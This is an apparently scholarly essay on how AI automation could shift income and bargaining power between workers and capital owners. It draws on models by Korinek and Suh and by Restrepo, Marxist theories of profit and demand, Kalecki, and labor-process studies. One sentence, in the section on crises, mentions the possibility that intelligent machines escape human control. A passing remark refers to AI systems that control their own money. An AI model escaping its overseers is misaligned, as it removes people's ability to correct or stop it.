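Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, a is the weight of capital in production, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. If firms compete for both workers and machines, each earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Owners' income divided by workers' income is then:

(a/(1−a)) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

More machines per worker raise the labor share when σ is below one, because the exponent is then negative, and lower it when σ is above one and the exponent is positive. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40, and the number of machines doubles while the number of workers stays the same.

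| Elasticity | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 94 | 31 | 75% |
| 1 | 132 | 79 | 53 | 60% |
| 2 | 136 | 70 | 66 | 51% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 140 | 60 | 80 | 43% |

At 0.5, the owners have twice as many machines but earn less from them than before. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares such owners to people who own the oases in a desert. Each of them gains by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

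Workers' income does not fall in any row of the table. In this formula, adding more machines of an existing kind never lowers wages, so the labor share can shrink while pay rises. Wages can fall only if machines become able to do something they could not do before.

### What past data say

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It puts the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejects a value of one.

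The true figure may be lower still. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers to report large, statistically significant results more often, and correcting for it reduced the average to 0.5. When they gave more weight to the studies they considered best designed, such as those that compare industries instead of countries, the estimate fell to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6. Other economists might favor different studies, but their choices would have to be very different to produce a value above one.

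This is a problem for the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich grow richer by accumulating capital, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past and offers two further pieces of evidence. If production had not depended on scarce labor, inventors would have had more reason to save capital than labor, but they have mostly done the opposite. Growth would also have sped up with each improvement in technology, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

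Trammell nevertheless expects Piketty to be right about the future. Capital has needed labor because extra hammers are of little use without people to swing them, but robots can use tools themselves. Once robots can do all the work, the elasticity should rise above one and nearly all income should go to their owners. The old estimates cannot rule this out because they all come from economies in which many tasks needed a person.

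### Wages that rise before they collapse

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz distinguish technology that makes workers more productive from technology that replaces them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that the same invention can do both. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do more of the tasks. The economy needs every task, and the tasks are complements, so a lot of one does not make up for too little of another.

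A small example illustrates their formula. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and 400 machines, each as good as a worker at any task it can do. When machines can do 50 tasks, each of those tasks gets eight machines and each of the rest gets two workers, so workers are scarce and well paid. When machines can do 80 tasks, each automated task gets five machines and each of the others gets five workers. One more worker is then worth no more than one more machine, although a fifth of all tasks still need a person.

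With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, wages rise to 2.6 times their original level by the time machines can do about 55 tasks. They then fall to twice the original level at 70 tasks and return to it at 80. Output grows throughout, reaching five times its original level, while the labor share falls from 100 percent to 20. A lower elasticity changes how high wages peak, but the point at which workers stop being scarce depends only on the number of machines per worker. Low estimates of the elasticity from past data therefore give little reassurance that wages will hold up.

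Investment can postpone the fall. With more machines, workers in the remaining tasks become scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment in four scenarios:

- If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain, output and wages both keep growing, with output rising by about 2 percent a year.
- If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.
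- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and begin to recover around the ninth year.

The recovery in the last scenario is reassuring only if the tail exists. Other assumptions make even the first scenario worse for workers. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment runs into diminishing returns and workers eventually stop being scarce, even though some tasks remain for them. In one simulation, wages peak after about ten years. But if AI also speeds up research enough, better technology can make wages grow again after a collapse.

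Workers could mistake rising wages for safety, since higher pay and more demand for their skills could come just before a fall in wages as well as before further growth. They would also have the most bargaining power while wages are rising, which supports the advice to secure lasting protections early.

### Wages at the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages end up once AGI exists and computing power is abundant. AGI here includes physical work done by computer-controlled machines. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can reproduce any human work, but that computing always has other uses and so is never free. Suppose a machine needs $20 of computing to do what a plumber does in an hour. No employer would pay the plumber much more than $20, but hiring the plumber for less would save money, so competition between employers brings the wage to about $20.

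Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Growing food, producing energy and keeping order are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and much of the law may be supplementary. Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are below the cost of the computing that could replace them.

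According to Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. People could likewise gain from trade with AI by specializing in whatever it is least superior at, but Restrepo argues that they could not charge more than the computing needed to do the same work would cost. If people alone did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while AI produced more and more of everything else. The economy would then be short of that one thing, and it would be profitable to use computers to produce it too.

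Restrepo argues that total wages need not be lower after AGI than before, because workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. In a competitive economy, they should therefore earn at least that much outside it. But the labor share goes to zero. Estimates put a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so all of humanity could contribute no more than about 10^28, while Restrepo cites a guess that computers might one day reach 10^54. That is far off, since Restrepo puts all present computing at around 10^21, equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, though AI may need far less computing than a brain does for many jobs.

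The zone without AI is much like the groups that leave the economy in Roemer's test for exploitation, and it raises the same question of what people may take with them. In Restrepo's basic model, workers before AI need only their skills. Real workers also need land, energy and tools, just as the people in the bread example needed ovens. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce resources, but he expects AI to expand the supply of some of them. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, though this would help only workers who own land.

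Even on Restrepo's assumptions, a decent wage would not give workers structural power. If half of all workers stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". If a plumber who earns $20 went on strike, the employer could buy $20 worth of computing instead. During the transition to AGI, a few workers might briefly have a great deal of power. If automation is held back by a lack of better software, people whose skills software cannot yet match can charge a large premium, but it disappears at once when the last of their tasks is automated.

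### Tasks that resist automation and a taste for human service

The labor share could rise instead if some important work continues to need people. Trammell also describes this possibility, in which AI makes everything else cheap and people spend a growing part of their income on things that only labor can provide. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is one reason haircuts have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has a similar pattern over a shorter period. In each scenario, people move out of office and other cognitive jobs, where wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, and wages in other jobs grow faster. This holds even in the most extreme scenario, in which AI makes the economy 32 percent larger by 2030.

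Robots might eventually do those other jobs, but the economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that some work might stay human even then, because customers want a person to do it. He calls this the relational sector and includes teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent today. Food became cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their higher incomes on other things. Imas cites research that attributes over three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changes in prices. He expects people made richer by AI to spend more on human attention.

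Imas also has experimental evidence that people value exclusive things and think of AI products as less exclusive. In one experiment, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be able to have it. In another, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 percent. Imas also mentions Starbucks, which reduced staff and automated more of its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

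This evidence makes it likely that some human work will keep its value, but it comes from people who mostly still earn wages, so it cannot show how much work would be left if the customers were a small group of owners. Restrepo also doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. The therapist's wage has the same kind of ceiling as the plumber's if enough computing can always make up for the lack of a person, but not if some customers would refuse any machine.

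Imas thinks the labor share may fall but does not expect it to reach zero. He also notes that a tailor whose customers value human work may still have an employer who takes the profit. Korinek and Suh consider work that a society reserves for people, such as the jobs of priests and judges, and find that wages can keep growing if there is enough of it. Judges could cause more disruption by striking than a tailor could, because they could halt the courts, but they would depend on the law to keep machines from doing their work.

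Poor countries are in a weaker position under either view. They have caught up with rich countries partly by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell reports Korinek and Stiglitz's point that poor countries can no longer catch up this way when machines can replace the workers. Imas also worries about countries that make standard goods for export, because their people may not become rich enough to pay for one another's attention.

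### How a cheaper substitute changes the bargain

Korinek and Suh and Restrepo assume competitive markets, in which nobody has to bargain. In practice, workers and employers often negotiate, and economists usually describe the result with a simple formula:

wage = outside option + share × surplus

The outside option is what the worker would get without the job, for instance from another employer. The surplus is what the worker and employer together gain by agreeing. How they split it depends on how well each side can hold out without an agreement.

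Suppose a worker produces 100 a day and could get 30 elsewhere. The surplus is 70, and if the two sides split it equally, the wage is 30 + 35 = 65. Then a software company offers an AI that does the same work for 50 a day. The employer could now make 50 without the worker, so the surplus falls to 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, and the wage to 30 + 10 = 40. Just being able to buy the AI moves 25 a day from the worker to the employer, even though the employer has not bought it and the worker does the job as well as before.

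If the AI costs 25, it is cheaper than the least the worker would accept. The surplus is gone and the job ends.

In Restrepo's competitive market, a worker facing an AI that costs 50 would still earn about 50, because other employers would pay that much rather than buy the AI. The worker here gets 40 because no other employer offers more than 30. How far the wage falls also depends on when the employer can start using the AI. The calculation assumes the employer can do so as soon as talks stall, as it might hire strikebreakers. If the employer had to end the talks for good before using the AI, bargaining theory implies that its threat to do so would be credible only if the AI cost less than the wage of 65. An AI that costs 50 would then lower the wage to 50, and one that costs 80 would have no effect.

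Organization helps workers get a larger share of the surplus, but they gain less from it as the surplus shrinks. The table assumes that the employer can switch to AI immediately and that a union could raise the workers' share from half to three quarters.

| Cost of the AI | Surplus | Wage without a union | Wage with a union | Gain from the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 70 | 65 | 82.50 | 17.50 |
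| 80 | 50 | 55 | 67.50 | 12.50 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 25 | None | No job | No job | 0 |

In Wright's terms, workers' associational power multiplies their structural power, so even a three-quarters share of the surplus is worth nothing when there is no surplus. The result would be different if the AI could not work without the worker. If such an AI raised the worker's output to 160 at no cost, the surplus would be 130 and the wage without a union would rise to 95.

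AI would probably affect other employers too, and so reduce workers' outside option. With an outside option of 10 instead of 30, the wage would be 30 if the AI cost 50. If the AI cost 25, the job would survive, but at a wage of 17.50. This is the effect of Marx's reserve army, and it shows how people can stay employed while losing most of their bargaining power. An unemployment benefit raises wages but makes it easier for a machine to undercut workers.

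A basic income would work differently because people would receive it with or without the job, so it would not change the surplus. It could still help them hold out for a larger share, as Weeks and Srnicek expect. But with the AI at 50, even winning the whole surplus would raise their wage by only 10.

### Votes, organization, force and law

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit criticizes economists' work on AGI much more broadly. He argues that economists tend to change a few numbers and assume that the structure of society stays the same, and he considers most of the resulting models irrelevant or misleading. This seems too harsh on their account of wages, since the models explain why pay could rise before it falls and why it might not fall to zero. The criticism is fairer when applied to what the models imply about power.

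Korinek and Suh use a single representative household that supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household becomes richer because it receives the income from the machines. In a real economy, people other than the workers would receive that income, and they would have reasons to keep it. Their control of the machines would also depend on courts and police, which Korinek and Suh take for granted. Korinek and Suh's model also leaves out the damage that people could do by revolting, which Mohseni's model includes.

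The wage formula represents workers' organization only through the number for the workers' share. It does not explain how a union gets its members to act together, or whether they would still do so if many expected to lose their jobs. It also leaves out what a union might win outside the workplace, such as a law that limits automation.

Governments appear in the models mainly as a source of good policies. Restrepo suggests redistributing the income from computing, or treating computing as a public resource. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation from about the fourteenth year of their 20-year scenario. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced. A government that answered to wage earners might accept some of this loss. Neither model explains why a government would do so once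 it no longer needed their work or their taxes.

Law can change the bargain more directly. With the AI at 50, a minimum wage of 45 would raise the worker's pay by 5, but a minimum of 60 would end the job. A rule requiring a human operator for every AI system would have a larger effect, because the employer could no longer use the AI alone. The operator's wage would return to at least 65 and stay there as long as the government enforced the rule.

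## Models of profit and demand without wage earners

Models of wages usually assume that owners can sell whatever their machines produce. Many Marxists have doubted this, and some have argued that production without workers could not be profitable. If either objection were right, employers as a class could never do without workers, and automation would hurt sales or profits before workers had lost all their leverage.

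### The falling rate of profit

Marx divided an employer's spending into constant capital (c), which pays for machines and materials, and variable capital (v), which pays wages. In his account, machines only pass their own value on to the product, so all surplus value (s) comes from the workers. The rate of profit is:

s / (c + v)

Suppose an employer spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and the workers produce surplus value of 20. The rate of profit is 20 percent. After automation, the employer spends 98 on machines and materials and 2 on wages. If surplus value still equals the wage bill, it is now 2, and the rate of profit is 2 percent. Even if the remaining workers worked for nothing, the employer would make only about 4 percent, because the total value they add is only 4.

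The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel concluded that capitalism could not survive full automation. In *Late Capitalism*, from the early 1970s, he called the removal of workers from production the system's "absolute inner limit". In *Marx, the Present Crisis and the Future of Labour* (1985), he therefore expected that owners would never fully automate production. He predicted partial automation, a long depression and a "dual society", in which some workers keep regular jobs with social insurance and the rest live on casual work without it. He wanted unions to prevent this by immediately winning a 35-hour week with no loss of pay.

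Morris-Suzuki (1984), in *Robots and Capitalism*, tested Mandel's view against Japan, where the number of industrial robots rose from about 3,000 in 1978 to over 19,000 in 1982. Between the mid-1970s and 1982, manufacturing employment grew by about 3 percent and the rate of profit stayed between 5 and 6 percent. Morris-Suzuki acknowledged that automation might have been too recent or too limited for its effects to show, but suggested another explanation. As robots take over production, companies get their surplus value from the people who design new products and write the robots' software. Software never wears out, so its cost per product keeps falling as more are made. Once rivals have the same technique, the profit disappears, so companies have to keep innovating.

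Morris-Suzuki agreed with Mandel that capitalism could not survive the automation of everything, including services, but argued that innovation would keep people at work for a long time. That argument was reasonable in 1984, but AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so innovation may not need many people either.

AI companies fit the pattern of rising spending on machines. Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* reports that training GPT-3 cost several million dollars in computing, that GPT-4 probably cost $50 million to $100 million, and that the industry projects costs of up to $1 billion for later models. Labor is a small part of these costs. Timcke sees the AI boom as a sign that investors lack profitable opportunities elsewhere, and doubts that sales will cover the expense. The companies' heavy losses are consistent with this view,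 but young companies can also lose money because they are spending heavily to grow. Timcke reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year.

A more basic problem for the theory is that automation reduces c as well as v and s, because Marx measured the value of machines by the labor it takes to make them. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same, a new method that saves an employer money at current prices cannot lower the general rate of profit. If robots build robots without human labor, c, v and s are all zero, and Marx's formula for the rate of profit is undefined.

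The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev argued in 1898 that owners could make a profit in an economy run entirely by machines. Suppose 100 robots can build 110 new ones before they wear out. The owner ends up with 10 percent more robots without anyone working, whatever the price of a robot. A Marxist can reply that the extra robots are not surplus value, since only labor creates value. But the owner could still exchange them for land or use them as an army, so a Marxist who makes this reply keeps Marx's definition but gives up the prediction that the economy would break down.

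### A second sector that needs people

In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanović (2026) accepts Marx's formula for the sake of argument and still expects profits to survive. He divides the economy into a sector that uses hardly any labor and one that uses a lot. As AI takes over routine production, he expects people to want more of the work that humans do better or that customers prefer a human to do. His examples include nursing, sports, coaching, fine cooking and creative writing. An AI-generated ice skater might move just as beautifully, he writes, but human audiences would probably not enjoy the performance as much.

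In a simple example of how profits could reach the automated sector, its owners spend 100 on machines and nothing on wages, so it creates no surplus value. Owners in the human sector, which employs nurses and cooks, spend 20 on equipment and 80 on wages, and their workers produce surplus value of 80. Investors move to the human sector for its higher rate of profit, so its prices fall and those of automated goods rise. This continues until both sectors earn the same rate of profit, which is 80 divided by 200, or 40 percent. Each sector then makes 40, so half of the surplus value that the human sector's workers produce goes to the owners of the machines.

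The human sector has to be large to keep up the average rate of profit. With 10 in wages and 10 in surplus value instead of 80 and 80, the rate would be 10 divided by 130, or about 8 percent. Milanović says that the growth of AI must bring about an equivalent growth in labor-intensive work if profits are to hold up. This requirement doesn't show that the work will appear. To argue that it will, he relies on people's taste for human service, as Imas does.

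If he is right, owners as a class still need workers, including the owners who employ nobody. But a strike by nurses or chefs would not stop the machines. It would give the strikers power over their own employers and customers, and perhaps over a government worried about hospitals. The strikers contribute to an AI company's profits only in Marx's accounting, and the company might not notice the strike.

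Milanović also makes an argument that does not depend on Marx's theory of value. He asks who would buy the goods if nobody earned wages, and expects demand and profits to collapse without either new human work or a massive redistribution of income. A reader of the essay objected that owners could buy the goods themselves.

### Whether anyone could buy the goods

This is the problem of realization that Marx raised in the *Grundrisse*. Mandel illustrated it with a joke that was already well known in 1985. A factory manager asks a union activist what will happen to the union when robots have replaced all the workers. The activist asks what will happen to the manager's profits, since "robots unfortunately don't buy goods".

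Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary, gave the argument its most extreme form in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). Workers can buy only as much as their wages allow. Owners consume part of the surplus and want to invest the rest, but first they have to sell the goods that contain it. If they sell machines to one another, those machines will produce more goods, which also need buyers. Luxemburg concluded that capitalism could keep growing only by selling to people outside it, such as peasants and the inhabitants of colonies.

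The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had already argued the opposite, that production could grow indefinitely, however little people consumed, as long as industries grew in the right proportions to one another. Factories could make machines that made more machines. In 1905 he imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one. This last worker would run all the machines, which would produce new machines and everything the owners wanted to consume. The working class would have disappeared without disrupting the growth of capital. Luxemburg found the idea of machines that exist only to make more machines absurd.

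The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out what each side had got right. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, starts from a simplified economy without a government or foreign trade, in which workers spend all their wages. Output is then equal to wages plus profits. It is also equal to the total that people spend, which consists of workers' consumption, investment and owners' consumption. Since workers' consumption equals wages, the two cancel out:

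profits = investment + owners' consumption

Kalecki argues that the right side of the equation determines the left. Owners can decide how much to invest and consume next year, but not how much they will sell or earn, so their spending as a group determines their profits as a group.

Suppose wages are 600, investment is 250 and owners' consumption is 150. Output is 1,000 and profits are 400. The table shows what happens if machines replace all the workers.

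| | With wages | No wages, owners spend the same | No wages, owners spend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Investment | 250 | 250 | 600 |
| Owners' consumption | 150 | 150 | 400 |
| Output | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Profits | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |

Profits stay at 400 in the second case because owners lose 600 in sales but also save 600 in wages. Output falls by more than half. To keep all their machines busy, owners have to spend an extra 600 themselves, and then all of the output belongs to them.

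Owners would fare very differently depending on what their firms sell. If wages take 60 percent of sales revenue in every industry, the firms that supply workers, such as supermarkets, sell goods for 600 and make a profit of 240. Without wages, they lose their customers and that profit. The firms that make machines and luxuries, such as builders of data centers and yachts, still sell goods for 400, and they now keep the 240 that they used to pay in wages.

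Kalecki's rule shows that profit is possible without wages, but profits could still fall. Much of the investment of 250 probably went into shops and factories that served workers, and the owners of those businesses would stop investing. If investment fell to 50, profits would fall to 200. Kalecki thought that such a fall could lead to further falls, since idle machines make owners more cautious, and he saw no reason why investment had to recover. He also thought that neither Marx nor modern economists had explained what determines investment in the long run.

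On this view, owners' investment decisions matter most. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, similarly reads Luxemburg as a theorist of too little investment rather than too little consumption. Mattick (1962), in *The Economics of Cybernation*, denies that Marx explained crises by workers' lack of money, although Marx did draw attention to it. Kalecki criticizes Luxemburg for assuming that owners decide as a class whether to invest. In practice each firm decides for itself, so firms may keep investing even when the class as a whole has no obvious market.

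Governments can also supply the missing demand. Kalecki observed in 1968 that state spending, especially on weapons, had become a more important outside market than those Luxemburg had in mind. This spending adds to demand even if owners pay for it through taxes, because in his account they do not cut their own spending to match. By this arithmetic, a government could tax owners 100 and give the money to people without jobs, and profits after tax would still be 400, because the 100 would come back as sales. Owners as a group would lose nothing as long as the machines would otherwise stand idle. Once the machines were fully occupied making goods for the owners, feeding everyone else would leave the owners with fewer goods.

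*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) formally models an economy in which people's purchasing power comes from what they own instead of from wages. The economy reaches a stable equilibrium in which each person's access to scarce goods depends on their share of purchasing power and scarce assets. Even if automation makes other goods very cheap, people may still lack access to things that remain scarce, such as land. Because the model assumes that supply matches demand, it cannot rule out the slump that worried Kalecki.

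### Layoffs that shrink the market

Firms could face a milder version of the problem long before an economy lost all its wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but every firm in the industry shares the loss of that worker's spending.

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, each worker earns 100 and AI can do the same job for 40, so a layoff saves the firm 60. The worker finds 20 in other income, so the industry loses 80 in sales, but the firm that made the layoff bears only 8 of that loss and gains 52 overall. If all ten firms lay off workers at the same rate, each saves 60 and loses 80 for every job it cuts, and all of them are worse off than if none had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and keep its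 workers, but two competitors would still automate, since each would save 60 per layoff and bear only 40 of the lost sales.

When some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms don't automate all of them, but they still automate too many. If AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their pay, firms in a very competitive industry automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their joint profits. Better AI widens the gap because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when all firms automate.

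Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits or a basic income would not change a firm's reasons for automating, because neither affects what it gains from one more layoff. They recommend taxing each automated task by the loss it causes other firms, which is 72 in the example. They think severance pay would only reduce the problem unless it replaced all the lost income. In this example, however, severance of 60 per layoff would cancel the saving and remove the reason to automate. An industry-wide union might win that, much as strong unions in Wright's account stop firms from undercutting one another, but a union at one firm would risk driving its employer out of business.

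The result depends on where the money goes. In the main version of the model, owners spend nothing in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that owners' spending removes the problem only if it replaces all the lost sales. In the example, owners would have to spend 80 for every 60 they save. But the 40 that a firm pays for AI per layoff also leaves the industry permanently. It goes to AI companies and their suppliers, and other industries gain if they spend it. The industry's loss of 20 per layoff is that 40 minus the 20 that the laid-off worker still spends. This fits Kalecki's account, in which profits move between owners and need not disappear. The model also measures money rather than goods, so, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, it leaves out the benefit to consumers when AI makes products cheaper.

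A week before they finished their paper, a more dramatic version of the same idea frightened investors. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah, is a fictional memo from June 2028, presented as a scenario, not a prediction. Companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and managers with AI agents, then spend the savings on more AI. According to the summary in Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, the US stock market falls by 38 percent, and well-paid borrowers default on their mortgages. The economy produces "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computers but never reaches ordinary consumers.

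According to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the loss of office jobs would reduce demand by more than those workers' share of wages suggests, because people with high incomes do a large part of a country's spending and their jobs are also the most exposed to AI. Owners might not make up the difference by consuming more. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates that, in a simplified economy with two groups of households, an extra dollar of wealth from AI profits adds only about 1.6 cents to consumption. That figure excludes investment, the other term in Kalecki's sum.

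Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, replied to Citrini that profits also get spent, invested or taxed. By the rules of national accounting, if output rises, somebody must be buying it. Demand could collapse for long only if wages fell and no rise in investment, government payments or foreign demand made up for it. Citadel also argued that rapid automation would make computing more expensive, until people became cheaper than AI for some tasks.

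The accounting point correctly rules out rising output that nobody buys, but output can still fall. Firms that can't sell their goods stop making them, as when output fell from 1,000 to 400 in the earlier example. Citadel's list of conditions is more useful because it is close to Kalecki's, and in both the outcome depends on whether someone other than wage earners spends.

In early 2026 the labor market looked more like Citadel's account than Citrini's. Citadel put US unemployment at 4.28 percent, with advertisements for software engineers up 11 percent in a year. But Citrini's crisis was set in 2028, and workers can fare badly for a long time without any crisis. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky compared the present to the "Engels' pause" in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Industry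 evidently found enough buyers then without paying its workers more.

### A crisis or a change of customers

Mandel expected a shortage of consumers to hold automation back. Firms would accumulate machines they could not use profitably, and the resulting depression would limit how far capitalists could replace workers. He thought it conceivable that intelligent machines might one day escape human control, but he considered this very far off and expected capitalism to reach its limits long before then.

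The AI disempowerment argument includes no such limit. Kulveit and colleagues treat consumer spending as one more kind of influence that people would lose along with their wages. Businesses would sell less to households and more to owners, governments and one another, and perhaps to AI systems that control their own money. This is consistent with Kalecki's rule, because an AI company that buys chips from an automated factory is investing, and the factory owner profits even if no household ever uses the result. Kulveit and colleagues consider such an economy a danger to people outside it, though Tugan-Baranovsky described nearly the same one in 1905 as evidence that capitalism was stable.

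Kalecki's reasoning supports the disempowerment argument that such an economy is possible, but it also supports the Marxist view that the transition would not be smooth. If wages fell faster than other spending rose, firms that serve ordinary people would go bankrupt, banks might fail with them, and investment in AI could fall. The owners of those firms would also have a reason to support payments to people without jobs, which would give the unemployed some powerful allies for a while. As the economy shifted to other customers, these owners would either start serving those customers or lose their influence.

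Such a slump would not give workers much power, because it would enlarge the reserve army of the unemployed, and people without money cannot threaten a boycott. Marxists who welcomed a crisis expected an organized working class to make use of it. Mandel admitted in 1985 that if robots greatly reduced the number of wage earners, they would threaten the future of socialism as well as capitalism, because he believed that no other class could build a socialist society.

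The two views also imply different patterns of spending. If Mandel was right, investment should eventually fall along with wages. If demand can shift to other customers, investment and government purchases should make up a growing share of the economy while the household share shrinks and profits hold up. Citadel put spending on AI infrastructure at about 2 percent of US output in early 2026, while consumer spending still makes up nearly 70 percent.

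## Workplace studies of skill and control

Labor-process theory, which grew out of Marx's chapters on the factory, starts from his point that an employer who has bought people's time still has to get the work out of them. Models of wages and demand usually leave out this problem and assume that an employer who pays for work receives it. Labor-process researchers have taken factory jobs, interviewed engineers and compared plants, so they can describe how power shifts inside a job in far more detail than a model can.

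### Buying time and getting work

Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) revived the subject after decades of neglect. Braverman, a former coppersmith, argues that an employer can calculate fairly precisely what a machine will add to each product but cannot do the same for a worker, because how much people do depends on their attitude, their past, their working conditions and their supervisors. Early employers often avoided this problem by buying finished work instead of time. Merchants gave out materials for people to work up at home, and skilled spinners in cotton mills hired their own helpers. As late as 1870, many British workers still worked directly for a subcontractor. These arrangements left skilled workers to decide how to do the job.

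Employers who took over that decision could also divide the job among lower-paid workers. In 1832 the English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out that someone who does a whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy parts. In the early 1900s, American meatpackers divided butchering into more than thirty specialties, at wages from 16 to 50 cents an hour. If a batch of carcasses took ten hours of work and only two required the best knife skills, a 50-cent butcher would cost $5 for the whole batch. If the butcher did only those two hours and 18-cent workers did the rest, the batch would cost $2.44, even if nobody worked any faster.

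The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor extended this approach from dividing jobs to dictating every movement in them. Starting in 1880, he spent 26 years on experiments in cutting metal, which depended on twelve variables, such as the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. He reduced the results to a special slide rule, and his machinists had to follow its settings instead of their own judgment. Braverman finds three principles in Taylor's system:

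1. Managers collect the knowledge that workers have of their trade and turn it into rules.
2. Managers move all planning into an office. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution.
3. Managers use what they have learned to tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

Once the employer has written down what workers know about a job, those workers are easier to replace. The job takes less training, so more people can do it and the wage can fall. Managers who know how long a task takes can also tell when workers are holding back. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

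In Taylor's best-known story, a laborer he called Schmidt loaded 47½ tons of iron a day at the Bethlehem steelworks, walking and resting when a man with a watch told him to. Schmidt earned $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. Only one in eight men in his gang could have kept up. Braverman adds that employers usually cut such bonuses once the faster pace had become normal, a practice Taylor complained about.

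Taylor was promoting his own system, so his stories, like Ure's, are better evidence of what employers wanted than of what they got. Braverman's account of deskilling concentrates on marketplace power, which workers have when they are hard to replace. Workers who are easy to replace within a week may still be able to stop a factory for a day, as assembly-line workers showed.

### Why record-playback lost

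In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble examined a case in which engineers could choose between a technology that relied on workers' skill and one meant to do without it. He interviewed the engineers, read project records and visited factories that used automatic machine tools to cut metal parts.

General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The system thus complemented the machinist's skill. Its rival, numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated in 1952, was supposed to replace that skill. Programmers described the part mathematically and translated the description into coded instructions, so no machinist was needed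 to make the tape.

Numerical control beat record-playback partly because the US Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not produce. It was also expected to save more on labor and on the templates that guided the cutting tools. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959 and agreed to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, so toolmakers had little reason to develop anything cheaper.

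Managers also wanted control over the shop floor. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. At a demonstration of record-playback soon afterward, one visitor asked for a machine that would "do what we say, not what we do". An engineer who had worked on both record-playback and numerical control told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speed and output, while numerical control gave that control to management.

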